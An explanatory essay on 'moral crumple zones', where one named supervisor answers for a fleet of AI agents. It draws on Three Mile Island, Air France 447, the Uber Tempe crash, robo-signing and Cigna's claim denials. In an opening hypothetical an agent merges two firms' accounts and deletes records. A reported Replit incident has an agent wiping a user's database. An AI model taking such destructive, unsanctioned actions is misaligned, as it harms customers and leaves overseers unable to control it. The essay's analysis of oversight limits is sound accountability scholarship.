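# Moral crumple zones: when one person answers for a fleet of AI agents

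## What a moral crumple zone is and why fleets of agents can create one

A moral crumple zone is the position of a person who is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had limited control over it. For example, a wholesale company might list one employee as responsible for twenty AI agents that answer suppliers, correct invoices and maintain the customer database, all at the same time. One morning, while she checks a refund that one agent has proposed, another agent merges the accounts of two different firms, deletes the records it has classed as duplicates, and starts its next task. She finds out that afternoon, when one of the firms calls. Her manager names her on the company's incident form as the person responsible.

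She did not pick the software or give it permission to delete records, and nobody asked her whether twenty was a sensible number. She may still have done something wrong, perhaps by ignoring an alert, but her name would have gone into the box either way.

### Where the term comes from

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) introduced the term in *Moral Crumple Zones* for cases in which people pin responsibility for an action on someone who had limited control over what an automated or autonomous system did. The comparison behind the name already appears in *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'*, the University of Miami School of Law's announcement of an April 2016 talk in Miami where she presented an earlier version. A car's crumple zone is the part of the body that folds up in a crash and absorbs the force of the impact to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest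 human operator can end up taking the blame for a failure, which protects the technology instead of the person.

The idea grew out of the history of aircraft autopilots. Elish and Hwang (2015), in *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, studied American court cases, regulations and accident investigations, and found that autopilot makers did not take on more of the responsibility as autopilots took over more of the flying. In one case, a small plane crashed in the turbulence behind a jet, and the court faulted the pilot for leaving the autopilot off. In another, the plaintiff argued that the crew had switched the autopilot off by accident because the switch had no guard. The court held that a warning in the equipment manual was sufficient protection. A federal rule makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft, and courts have consistently upheld it.

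Manufacturers did sometimes lose. A jury found against Piper Aircraft on evidence that the autopilot had malfunctioned just when it should have disengaged, but a crash usually destroys such evidence. Pilot error, Elish and Hwang wrote, is "the most convenient explanation for all parties except the pilot." They already called the person in this position a "liability sponge", someone who absorbs the liability for actions that many people and machines had a part in.

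Elish thinks a moral crumple zone forms only in some automated systems, where many people and machines share control of the outcome, responsibility stays with the operator closest to it, and the technology keeps its reputation afterwards. Autopilot certification shows how that last condition can come about. An autopilot counts as working correctly if the pilot has a set time to react after a malfunction, which is three seconds in cruise and one second on approach. The certificate does not cover what goes wrong between pilot and machine during the handover. If the plane crashes even though the autopilot met its specification, the failure can only be attributed to the pilot.

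Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s with six known accidents involving massive overdoses. When a technician typed certain commands quickly, the machine released radiation but displayed an error suggesting that it hadn't, so the technician gave another dose. Elish offers two reasons why the blame went to the manufacturer. The technician could not have known about the malfunction except from patients who reported pain. And by the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had traced the fault to the software. Moral crumple zones tend to form in the days after a well-publicised accident, around an operator who could see that something was wrong, as at Three Mile Island. The supervisor of a fleet of agents looks more like the plant operators than the Therac technician, because she has a screen, a log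 and a stop button, so after an accident it will seem that she could have known.

An essay published by AIhub adds to Elish's account that the person in the crumple zone also does the unseen corrective work that prevents most failures, while the AI gets the credit for the reliability. If the wholesale employee has undone forty bad merges since the spring, the company's figures show forty fewer failures, and the agents look very dependable. When she misses one, those figures make it easier to blame her.

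### Scapegoats, gaps and deserved blame

Someone who picks a scapegoat usually knows or suspects that the fault lies elsewhere, but a moral crumple zone can form without anyone choosing whom to blame. Elish calls the moral crumple zone "more than just the articulation of a scapegoat" because it results from how the system divides control and responsibility. The 2016 announcement describes the human as a component that "is intended to bear the brunt" of the penalties, while the 2019 article says only that the component bears it. A manager who fills in the "accountable owner" line in good faith can create a moral crumple zone months before anything goes wrong.

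A responsibility gap is close to the opposite problem. Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) used the phrase for harms done by learning machines that nobody controls enough to be justly held responsible. He imagined a Mars vehicle that learns from its own video which terrain is easy to cross, and then drives into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle gained the relevant experience after landing. Matthias concluded that nobody is responsible and society has to bear the loss.

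In a responsibility gap, no one takes responsibility, while in a moral crumple zone, it falls on someone who should not bear it, or should not bear all of it. A gap can lead to a crumple zone. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, note that when people cannot find a legitimate target for their anger, their wish for a scapegoat may grow. They also point out that gaps can arise without learning machines. Large organisations have long produced them through what philosophers call the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to an outcome that each has a fair excuse.

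But a moral crumple zone can also exist where there is no gap. Suppose a manager at the wholesale company ignored the IT department's advice and gave the agents permission to delete records. The manager is then plainly at fault for the lost accounts, and blaming the employee hides his responsibility. This is probably the more common case inside companies, since somebody decided the permissions and staffing levels.

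The operator can still be at fault. Elish says that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse. Matthias treats responsibility as a matter of degree, so an operator with less control bears less of it, or none. We should therefore compare the operator's share of the blame with her share of the control. If the employee saw an alert and went to lunch despite having the time and authority to stop the agent, she deserves blame for that, but not for the agent's delete permission.

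Elish studied how the press and official reports, mostly American, distribute fault. She left theories of legal liability aside, a limit that later users of the term often forget. Calling someone a moral crumple zone therefore does not settle whether a court would hold that person liable. Elish did expect public perceptions to influence formal judgements, and she worried that people who believe themselves at fault may not use their legal rights.

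### Agents, fleets and the people around them

An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal, plans the steps and carries them out with software tools. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts with its tools, observes the result and repeats. A language model does the planning. The software around it, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back. The harness may include checkpoints where a person has to approve the next step.

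People who set an agent to work delegate discretion as well as action, as Passi and Singh (2026) put it in *The Oversight Fallacy*. An employee who tells an agent to tidy up the customer database, for example, also leaves it to decide what counts as a duplicate. Tech Policy Press' *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* traces several incidents to this kind of delegation, in which people authorise a task but the agent carries it out through single operations, each plausible by itself. In its example, an entrepreneur asked an agent made by the software company Replit to build a database, and lost the database to a series of such operations.

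A fleet is several agents working at the same time under one person's name. The builder is the company that makes the agents (the "provider" in the EU AI Act). The deployer is the organisation that puts them to work, here the wholesale company. The named supervisor is the person the deployer has recorded as responsible for the fleet, however much or little control she actually has.

"Responsible" can mean at least three things, and people often confuse them. Someone is answerable if they owe others an explanation, blamed if others judge them to be at fault, and liable if the law requires them to pay or undergo punishment. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish the duty to explain from culpability, since people often explain themselves when no one has done wrong. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) go further in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, arguing that whoever sets an agent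 to work must answer for what it does, regardless of fault.

A company can also be liable without being to blame. In one of the autopilot cases, a malfunction threw an airliner into a sudden manoeuvre and injured a passenger. The jury found that the airline had taken due care, but a California appeal court reversed the decision, ruling that the airline had to prove that the cause was unknown and unpreventable. Elish and Hwang class this as strict liability, which does not depend on fault. So the wholesale employee might owe her manager a full account of the morning and deserve no blame, and her company might still have to compensate the customer.

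### What changes when one person answers for many agents

A person can watch one agent fairly closely, but not hundreds. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) concludes that oversight at that scale becomes a matter of choosing which agents to examine. Even twenty agents are a lot to supervise. Baum and colleagues use the example of a secretary agent that handles dozens of messages and meetings an hour. If "dozens" means only two dozen, twenty such agents would handle 480 items an hour, leaving a supervisor who does nothing else seven and a half seconds for each.

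She usually does have something else to do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes users who must oversee an agent while pursuing their own goal with it, and who stop paying attention to what they approve after enough requests. The tools do not help much either. Adomaitis, writing for the Swedish research institute RISE, reports a conversation with Sverker Janson, who can have seven agents open, each in its own terminal window. Someone working that way cannot really see what each agent is doing or how a decision in one window affects the work in another.

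Reading the records afterwards is slow. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to answer one trivia question: which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east? The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

Reviewers don't need to check every action. Reid and colleagues recommend leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules and having people review those that are high-impact or hard to undo. With well-sorted actions, a fleet of twenty agents may be easier to answer for than one badly configured agent, but someone has to do the sorting and judge correctly which actions are reversible. Setting other agents to watch the fleet is of limited help because, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out, they are open to the same failures, and spotting a problem does not prevent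 it. Reid and colleagues call the overloading of reviewers "oversight saturation" and warn that it can set in long before any failure gets through, so everything can look fine when reviewers are already overloaded.

The supervisor in the wholesale company also could not have stopped the deletion, because it was over before she could have known about it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a human in the loop lacks meaningful control if she gets the wrong evidence or arrives after the consequential change. A stop button is useless once an action has finished, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that rolling back may be impossible if the action was irreversible. A supervisor with one agent has this problem too, but a supervisor with twenty is nearly always looking at a different agent when it arises.

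Baum and colleagues make the best case for holding her responsible anyway. They accept that nobody can follow an agent action by action, but they argue that a person can exercise control earlier, by setting the agent's rules, limits and conditions for calling a human before it starts, and revising them after seeing what it did. On their view, someone who has done this had the opportunity to take precautions, and so must answer for the outcome even without fault. The argument seems right for a person who really sets the terms, but it does not apply to the wholesale employee, who received her agents with the terms already set. Baum and colleagues themselves distinguish an oversight role that someone really occupies from one that exists only on paper. They also say that the builder must supply a system that a person can oversee, and that the deployer must appoint someone competent to oversee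 it.

Many named supervisors are likely to be closer to the employee. Passi and Singh describe organisations that keep their existing workflows and designate a nearby person as "in charge", while builders, product defaults and the organisation's own priorities shape what the agents do. Builders have reasons to encourage this. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control". *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes a wider pattern in which the phrase "human in the loop" shifts liability to users and contractors while providers disclaim responsibility for downstream harms.

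The number of agents deserves particular scrutiny because a deployer can change it without changing the supervisor's appointment. If the wholesale company goes from twenty agents to forty, the supervisor's time per item falls from seven and a half seconds to less than four, but she is still the person named on the form.

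## Who was blamed in earlier automation accidents

Elish based the idea of the moral crumple zone mainly on three accidents, involving a nuclear plant in 1979, an airliner in 2009 and a self-driving test car in 2018. The airliner and car accidents have since led to criminal cases with opposite results. Arizona prosecutors charged the woman behind the wheel of the car but not the company. A Paris appeal court held the airline and the aircraft maker solely responsible, although the pilots had made serious mistakes.

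The facts of all three accidents are more mixed than the usual short accounts suggest. For each one, it helps to ask what failed, what the operator could see and do, whom people blamed first, and what later inquiries found.

### Three Mile Island

At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally cut off the water that carries heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit while trying to clear a clogged pipe. The reactor shut itself down and a relief valve opened to release rising pressure, both as designed. But the valve then stuck open, and cooling water drained through it for more than two hours.

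The control room's indicator light for that valve showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* found that the operators trusted the light and overlooked other indications that the valve was open. As Elish points out, no instrument measured the cooling water level directly. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the trivial ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed.

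The operators then turned a leak into a partial meltdown. An emergency system had started automatically and was pumping in a thousand gallons of water a minute. The operators thought there was already too much water, the danger they had learned to watch for, so they cut the flow to less than a hundred gallons a minute. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage if they had left the pumps alone, even with the valve stuck open.

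Two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". In May, an Associated Press story on a report by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, carried a similar headline and mentioned the control room's bad design only at the end. In the summer, Time's *Human error is to blame* covered another report by the regulator's staff. The staff had found the plant's equipment and emergency procedures good enough to prevent the serious consequences "if they had been permitted to function". Time thought this finding would be some comfort to the people who design and build reactors.

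The utility that ran the plant gave a more balanced account in a 15-minute film for tourists, where it blamed equipment failures, ambiguous instruments and the operators together. Time called this explanation glib.

The regulator also had a part in the accident it was judging. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at another plant, Davis-Besse, and the operators there had interfered with the emergency water in the same way. That reactor was running at 9 per cent of its power and the leak lasted only about twenty minutes, so nothing serious happened. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactors at both plants, warned in a memo that the same mistake could cause a very serious accident and urged the company to give operators clear instructions. An NRC official raised a similar danger in January 1978. Neither the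 company nor the regulator sent new instructions to the plants. One of the Three Mile Island operators had also complained to his superiors about the control room after an incident in April 1978, and the utility did nothing.

The Kemeny Commission found that "inappropriate operator action" was the major factor in making the Three Mile Island accident serious, but it did not accept operator error as the fundamental cause. The operators had poor training, confusing procedures and a control room unfit for an emergency, which the commission attributed to the utility, its suppliers and the regulator. With so many deficiencies, it thought an accident of this kind was "eventually inevitable".

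Elish reads the report less generously, because its early pages also state that the equipment was good enough that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been minor. "Human failures" could include those of managers and regulators, but most readers will think of the control room operators. A journalist who had covered the accident still blamed the operators in a 1999 television documentary, saying that the plant would have saved itself if they hadn't intervened.

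### Air France 447

Air France 447 was an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigator, the BEA, gives the timeline. At 2:10:05 a.m., the airspeed readings went wrong and the autopilot disconnected, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The flight computers also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

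The captain was resting. He had left the cockpit about eight minutes earlier without making it clear which of the two copilots would stand in for him, and the role fell to the one with much less experience.

The copilots had bad speed readings for about a minute at most, but by then the plane was already climbing steeply and losing speed. Their screens showed no message that the speed sensors disagreed. The stall warning sounded for 54 seconds and then stopped, although the stall had become worse. It stopped because the computers reject the data behind the warning when the measured speed is very low. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the data became valid and the warning started again. The two control sticks moved independently, so neither copilot could feel what the other was doing.

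The pilots still made serious mistakes. The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and less than a minute after the handover the aircraft was outside the range in which it could fly. His colleague noticed the climb and told him several times to descend. Both knew they had lost the speed readings, but neither called for the procedure that covers this failure. Neither mentioned the stall warning.

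The BEA lists these mistakes among the causes, then asks why two qualified pilots made them. Neither had practised flying by hand or handling unreliable speed readings at high altitude, though their training met the legal requirements. More broadly, the BEA criticises the assumption behind the cockpit procedures that a surprised crew would steady the plane, work out what had failed and find the right procedure. Flight 447 showed that a crew can lose its grasp of the situation before doing any of this.

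Airbus and Air France already knew the probes had problems. After earlier losses of speed readings, they had decided to fit a different model, and the first Air France aircraft received it on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash. The European regulator had reviewed the icing incidents and decided not to require the replacement. An Associated Press investigation, cited in Newsday (2026), found that Airbus had known about problems with this type of probe since at least 2002.

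When the final report came out in July 2012, American news outlets focused on the pilots. CNN said in its headline that they had "failed to react swiftly", and Elish notes that the icing problem Airbus had already recognised came up only in the second half of the story.

Elish connects the pilots' position to the American rule on the pilot in command, 14 CFR 91.3, which makes that pilot "the final authority" on the flight as well as responsible for it. The wording has stayed the same for decades. The rule did not decide the French case, but flight 447 shows a limit of such rules. Everyone knows before take-off who will answer for the flight, but that person may not be in control at the moment that matters. The captain of flight 447 was out of the cockpit when the aircraft stalled.

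The rule at least gives the pilot authority along with responsibility, which many company forms do not. A captain can refuse to take off, whereas the employee at the wholesale company was given responsibility without authority.

The French courts took almost 17 years to convict Air France and Airbus over the 2009 Rio-Paris crash. Investigating judges dropped the case in 2019, but the victims' families had that decision overturned. At the trial, even the prosecutors argued that a conviction was "impossible", according to the aviation magazine Airways. The court acquitted both companies in April 2023. Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports that the court found them careless in some respects but saw "no indisputable link of causality" between their carelessness and the crash. Prosecutors then appealed.

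On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter. It ruled that they were "solely and entirely responsible" for the deaths and called the crash a "foretold catastrophe", according to Airways. Air France was accused of failing to train pilots for iced-up sensors, and Airbus of not warning airlines urgently enough. Each company received the maximum fine of €225,000, and the two fines together come to less than €2,000 for each person who died.

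Both companies said they would appeal to the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases. It will review whether the appeal court applied the law correctly, without re-examining the facts, and can uphold the conviction, annul it or order another trial. As of early December 2026, the case still appears to be open.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had equipped with its own self-driving software. Rafaela Vasquez sat alone behind the wheel and was supposed to be ready to take over.

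The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates such accidents for the US government, and its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds. The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was more than 100 metres away. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then alternated between vehicle and unknown object, and finally classified her mostly as a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it couldn't predict that she would walk into the car's lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's engineers had made no provision for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

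With 1.2 seconds left, the software registered an emergency, but it did not brake. Uber had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so its engineers had built in a one-second pause during which the human driver was supposed to act. Vasquez received no alert when the pause began. An alarm sounded when it ended, a fifth of a second before the impact. Even then the software planned only a gentle slowdown, because Uber had ruled out hard braking when it could soften a crash but not prevent it.

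The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo both considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated twenty variations of the accident with its own system switched on. The car missed Herzberg in seventeen and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, so the real odds would have been somewhat worse, but switching the system off still removed a lot of protection.

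The car was moving for about half an hour, and Vasquez spent about a third of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. According to the NTSB, her phone records show that she was streaming a television show. Newsday (2023) reports that her lawyers later said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another phone. Vasquez had told investigators that she was using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data show no input from her in the last 19 minutes. Which account is true affects how badly we think of her, but in all of them she was looking at a screen. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

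Uber had made that inattention more likely. Less than five months earlier, according to Fortune (2019), it had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Its self-driving unit had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan, and the company rarely checked footage from the camera pointed at the driver. By the night of the crash, Vasquez had completed the same loop 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. The NTSB described her long distraction as typical of "automation complacency", the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that nearly always works.

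Public suspicion fell on the driver within days. The Tempe police chief told a reporter that "the Uber would likely not be at fault in this accident" and that he would not rule out charges against her. Nobody outside the investigation knew then how the software had classified Herzberg. The board's preliminary report, which described the software failures, came out two months later.

In its final report, the NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and failure to address their complacency as contributing factors. It also criticised Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. The board does not assign fault, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. The BEA has a similar policy. But "probable cause" sounds like a verdict, and a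 reader who sees only that line will think the board blamed the driver.

Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame, and that with only one person in the car an accident was bound to happen. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road.

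Uber's procedures required Vasquez to watch the road and the software's behaviour, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and record unusual events on the tablet. None of this required a phone, and her conviction seems fair as far as it goes. She is still a moral crumple zone, at least in part, because she answered for looking away while no court held anyone criminally responsible for the design that gave her a fifth of a second's warning. Of all these operators, she was the most clearly at fault. Her work was also the closest to supervising a fleet of agents, because she spent hours watching software that almost never required her to intervene.

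### Therac-25, where the maker took the blame

The Therac-25 radiation machine, Elish's counterexample, led to numerous lawsuits against its manufacturer. In June 1986 the New York Times attributed the overdoses to a "Computer Mistake" in a headline and referred to a computer malfunction in the article's first sentence. No commission was needed to correct this first impression.

The technicians had also made mistakes in the commands they typed so quickly. In another setting, this could easily have been called "human error" and led to a recommendation that technicians type more carefully, even though a typing mistake should not be able to give someone a lethal dose.

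The manufacturer was a better target for blame than the technicians, but blaming it did not settle which people at the company were at fault. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who used the Therac-25 as an example of the problem of many hands because numerous programmers and executives had a part in it.

### Signs that the operator will take the blame

Operators made mistakes in all four accidents, yet the Therac technicians mostly escaped blame, so a mistake alone doesn't explain much about who gets blamed. The circumstances around it seem to matter more. Four accidents are too few to tell how much, especially since Elish picked them to illustrate her idea, but a few circumstances recur that a supervisor or investigator can check for.

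The timing of blame is the easiest thing to check. The Los Angeles Times had an explanation of Three Mile Island after 14 days, while the Kemeny Commission needed seven months. The Tempe police chief had his explanation within about a week, while the NTSB needed twenty months. The Paris conviction took almost 17 years. The Therac-25 is the exception, because the investigation came before the publicity. When someone names a culprit, readers can therefore ask what anybody could have known by that date. If a fleet of agents loses a customer's records on Monday and the company blames someone by Tuesday, it probably chose that person based on their position in the company.

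People also blame what they can see. After the Tempe crash, television stations and websites replayed a clip of Vasquez looking down and then gasping. No similar clip showed the software changing its classification of the woman with a bicycle, or the meeting at which Uber decided that one driver per car was enough. Records of AI agents could easily be lopsided in the same way. An approval log may show the supervisor's name, the time and that she clicked "approve" after four seconds, while the decision to let the agents delete records may be in an old email or not written down at all.

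A more technical sign is that the machine "worked". At Three Mile Island, the regulator's staff found that the equipment would have coped if the operators had let it. The speed probes on flight 447 had met requirements stricter than the official standard, but the BEA found that most reported losses of speed readings at cruising altitude had occurred in conditions outside that standard. Uber's software reported no sensor or system failure during the fatal trip. It followed its designers' specification, which was bad. The Therac-25, by contrast, malfunctioned in a way that anyone could recognise.

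Like an autopilot certificate, an agent's specification may cover only mechanical failures and leave out the handover to a person. An agent can easily meet such a specification. In the wholesale company's bad merge, for example, every command may have run without an error message. If the builder reports that the agent performed to specification, the investigator should check whether the specification covered what the supervisor could see and how long she had to react.

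The last sign is a rule or document that names one person in advance. The pilot-in-command rule is the best example, and Uber's procedures had much the same effect by making the driver the main safeguard in an emergency. Such rules are often sensible, because somebody has to have the final say in a cockpit, but they become dangerous to the person named when others treat them as a finding about what happened. The captain of flight 447 was responsible for the aircraft under any such rule, but that doesn't explain why the probes iced up or why his copilots had never practised for it. People can also be blamed without being named. After Three Mile Island, the headlines read only "human error", and readers took that to mean the operators.

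### What the Paris ruling changes

The operator does not always take the blame, though people sometimes cite the moral crumple zone to argue otherwise. The Paris ruling is a counterexample, at least for now. The court had far more detail about the pilots' mistakes than any newspaper had in 2012, and still held the builder and the deployer solely responsible. Elish made a more modest claim, about public perceptions and only some automated systems. Juries can also divide the fault, as one did between a driver and Tesla.

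The companies could be "solely" responsible even though the BEA lists one pilot mistake after another, because the BEA was looking for causes, and a person can cause a disaster without being to blame for it. If an airline never teaches its pilots to handle a failure it knows about, their confusion is partly the airline's doing. The main French pilots' union, which welcomed the ruling, said it would be "unacceptable" to hold the pilots alone responsible and ignore the systemic failures, Newsday reports. But the court arguably went too far the other way, since a copilot who keeps the nose up through 54 seconds of stall warning has done something wrong by most standards. Shared responsibility would fit the BEA's evidence better than sole responsibility does, whichever side gets the larger share.

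The 2023 acquittal also matters for anyone who supervises agents. The trial court accepted that the companies had been careless, but acquitted them because it could not be certain that the carelessness caused the crash. Causation is harder to prove whenever an operator acts between a company's decision and the harm, as a supervisor does when she clicks "approve". If the manager gave the agents a permission they should never have had, and the supervisor then approved the deletion in four seconds, the company can say that her approval caused the loss.

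French courts seem willing to convict companies after air disasters, and Flight 447 is not the only example. France-Guyane's *Ouagadougou-Alger* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a Paris criminal court fined the airline Swiftair €225,000 for involuntary manslaughter over a 2014 crash in the Sahel that killed 116 people. Both convictions took more than ten years. In the Air France case, investigators had to recover the flight recorders from a depth of 3,900 metres, 23 months after the crash. Without the recorders, nobody would have known that the warning stopped when it should have continued. The appeal court convicted only the companies, which disappointed some of the Brazilian families, who had wanted executives on trial.

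Arizona prosecutors charged only the driver, even though a federal agency had documented the company's safety failings at length. Differences between French and American law may partly explain this, and so may who was available to charge. The pilots of flight 447 were dead, so a criminal court could try only the companies or the people who ran them, whereas Vasquez was alive, on video and easy to charge. A fleet supervisor will normally be alive too, and named on the form, so the Tempe case is probably the better guide to what she should expect.

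## What happened when people signed for more than they could check

The operators in those accidents each watched one machine. Someone in charge of a fleet of agents is more likely to approve finished work in bulk, so the closest precedents are people who signed far more than they could check. American bank employees swore to hundreds of foreclosure affidavits a day. Doctors at the health insurer Cigna signed batches of claim denials. British sub-postmasters signed monthly accounts that were wrong because of faulty software. The blame fell on different parties in each case, and the sub-postmasters, who had the least control over what they signed, fared worst.

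### Foreclosure affidavits in the United States

In about half of US states, a lender has to go to court to take a borrower's home. Lenders usually filed an affidavit in which an employee swore before a notary that they had personal knowledge of the debt. Judges routinely decided these cases without a trial, so it mattered a lot whether the employee had looked at the account.

Employees who signed foreclosure affidavits at large mortgage companies mostly hadn't checked the records behind them. The HUD Office of Inspector General, the US housing department's watchdog, examined five of these companies. *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (2012) includes testimony from a team leader at one of them, Ally Financial, who signed 400 affidavits a day, and up to 10,000 a month, without checking the records. If he did nothing else for eight hours, he had 72 seconds for each.

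The best evidence about the signers comes from Wells Fargo. For its separate *Wells Fargo Bank Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012), the watchdog interviewed 22 of them. Some admitted to signing up to 600 documents a day, and most checked only that their own name was typed correctly. In March 2008 they received an internal email saying that each day's documents would arrive at nine and had to be signed by noon, and encouraging them to set aside 30 minutes. They often had more than 100 affidavits to sign in that window, which left less than 18 seconds for each if they spent only the suggested 30 minutes.

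The signers knew this was wrong, and several told the bank so. They also told upper management that they couldn't handle the workload. Management cut the processing time from 5–7 days to 1–2. One mid-level manager tried to prove that her department was understaffed by having her team read and verify every affidavit for two weeks. Her superiors noticed the backlog within days and told her to go back to signing without reading.

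Wells Fargo had also made these employees "vice president of loan documentation", a title that came with no duty or authority except to sign. One of them had previously worked at a pizza restaurant and as a bank teller.

It is hard to say how many affidavits were wrong. At JPMorgan Chase, the auditors checked 36, and the bank could support the amounts owed in only four, partly because its software displayed some older records as zero. Three of those four contained errors. The errors the auditors found at Bank of America were small, between $16 and $470.

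In February 2012 the Justice Department and 49 state attorneys general announced a $25 billion settlement with the five lenders, with more than $20 billion going to relief for borrowers, such as reductions in what they owed. The lenders also had to base every affidavit on the signer's own review, train the signers and stop offering incentives that encouraged haste. These terms changed the signers' working conditions without punishing them.

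The best-known person to go to prison was Lorraine Brown, who ran DocX, a company that prepared documents for mortgage lenders. In 2013 a federal court sentenced her to five years. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Executive at Florida-Based Lender Processing Services Inc. Sentenced to Five Years*, the scheme lasted six years and put on file more than a million documents with forged or false signatures and fraudulent notarisations. National Mortgage News' *Former DocX President Sentenced in Florida for Robo-Signing Scam* reports from her plea agreement that employees signed under the direction of Brown and others. Michigan separately sentenced her to 40 months to 20 years for racketeering. Forging someone else's signature is worse than signing your own name to a document you haven't read, so her sentence isn't much of a guide to what an ordinary robo-signer risked.

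Nevada prosecutors charged people lower in the hierarchy. In 2011 they obtained a 606-count indictment against two title officers at DocX's parent company, and a notary pleaded guilty to notarising a signature she hadn't witnessed. A judge dismissed the case against the two officers in 2013.

### Batches of denials at Cigna

In March 2023 ProPublica and the Capitol Forum described a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The system checks each treatment against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna will cover it. If the patient's diagnosis isn't on the list, the claim goes to a company doctor, called a medical director, who can sign the denial.

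The reporters obtained internal records showing that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in those two months, which would take roughly one working week at the average pace. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor told the reporters.

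The system only saved money if each review cost almost nothing, so it would be unfair to blame the speed on lazy doctors. An ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars in staff time, so Cigna used to pay many small claims without looking at them. In 2014 it estimated that adding a test of the nervous system to the PxDx list would lead it to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, and it added the test. In another document, it estimated that only 5 per cent of patients would appeal a PxDx denial.

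The doctors also received a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared. Rucker and Armstrong (2024) reported in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* on Debby Day, a medical director who had been catching errors in patients' files, including a newborn's case filed under the mother's name. She said her bosses warned her in 2020 to work faster or risk losing her job. Her story concerns requests for approval before treatment rather than PxDx, but it suggests what could happen to a Cigna doctor who slowed down to check.

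Cigna called ProPublica's reporting "biased and incomplete" and said PxDx exists to speed up payments. In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an algorithm. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed with the court, it also disputed the 1.2-second figure and said its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

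Cigna is partly right. A doctor who only has to check whether a code is on a list may not need more than a few seconds. But in that case the list determines the decision, and the doctor adds little besides their name.

Patients sued Cigna, alleging that its insurance policies promise a medical director will decide what is medically necessary. Cigna argued that a doctor's sign-off was enough. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California held that the promise does not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot oversee the algorithm.

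At that stage the judge had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so nobody has yet proved the 1.2-second figure in court. He also dismissed much of the case, including every patient's claim for the unpaid benefits. Three of the six patients lost their PxDx claims because they didn't rebut Cigna's evidence that PxDx had never handled their bills.

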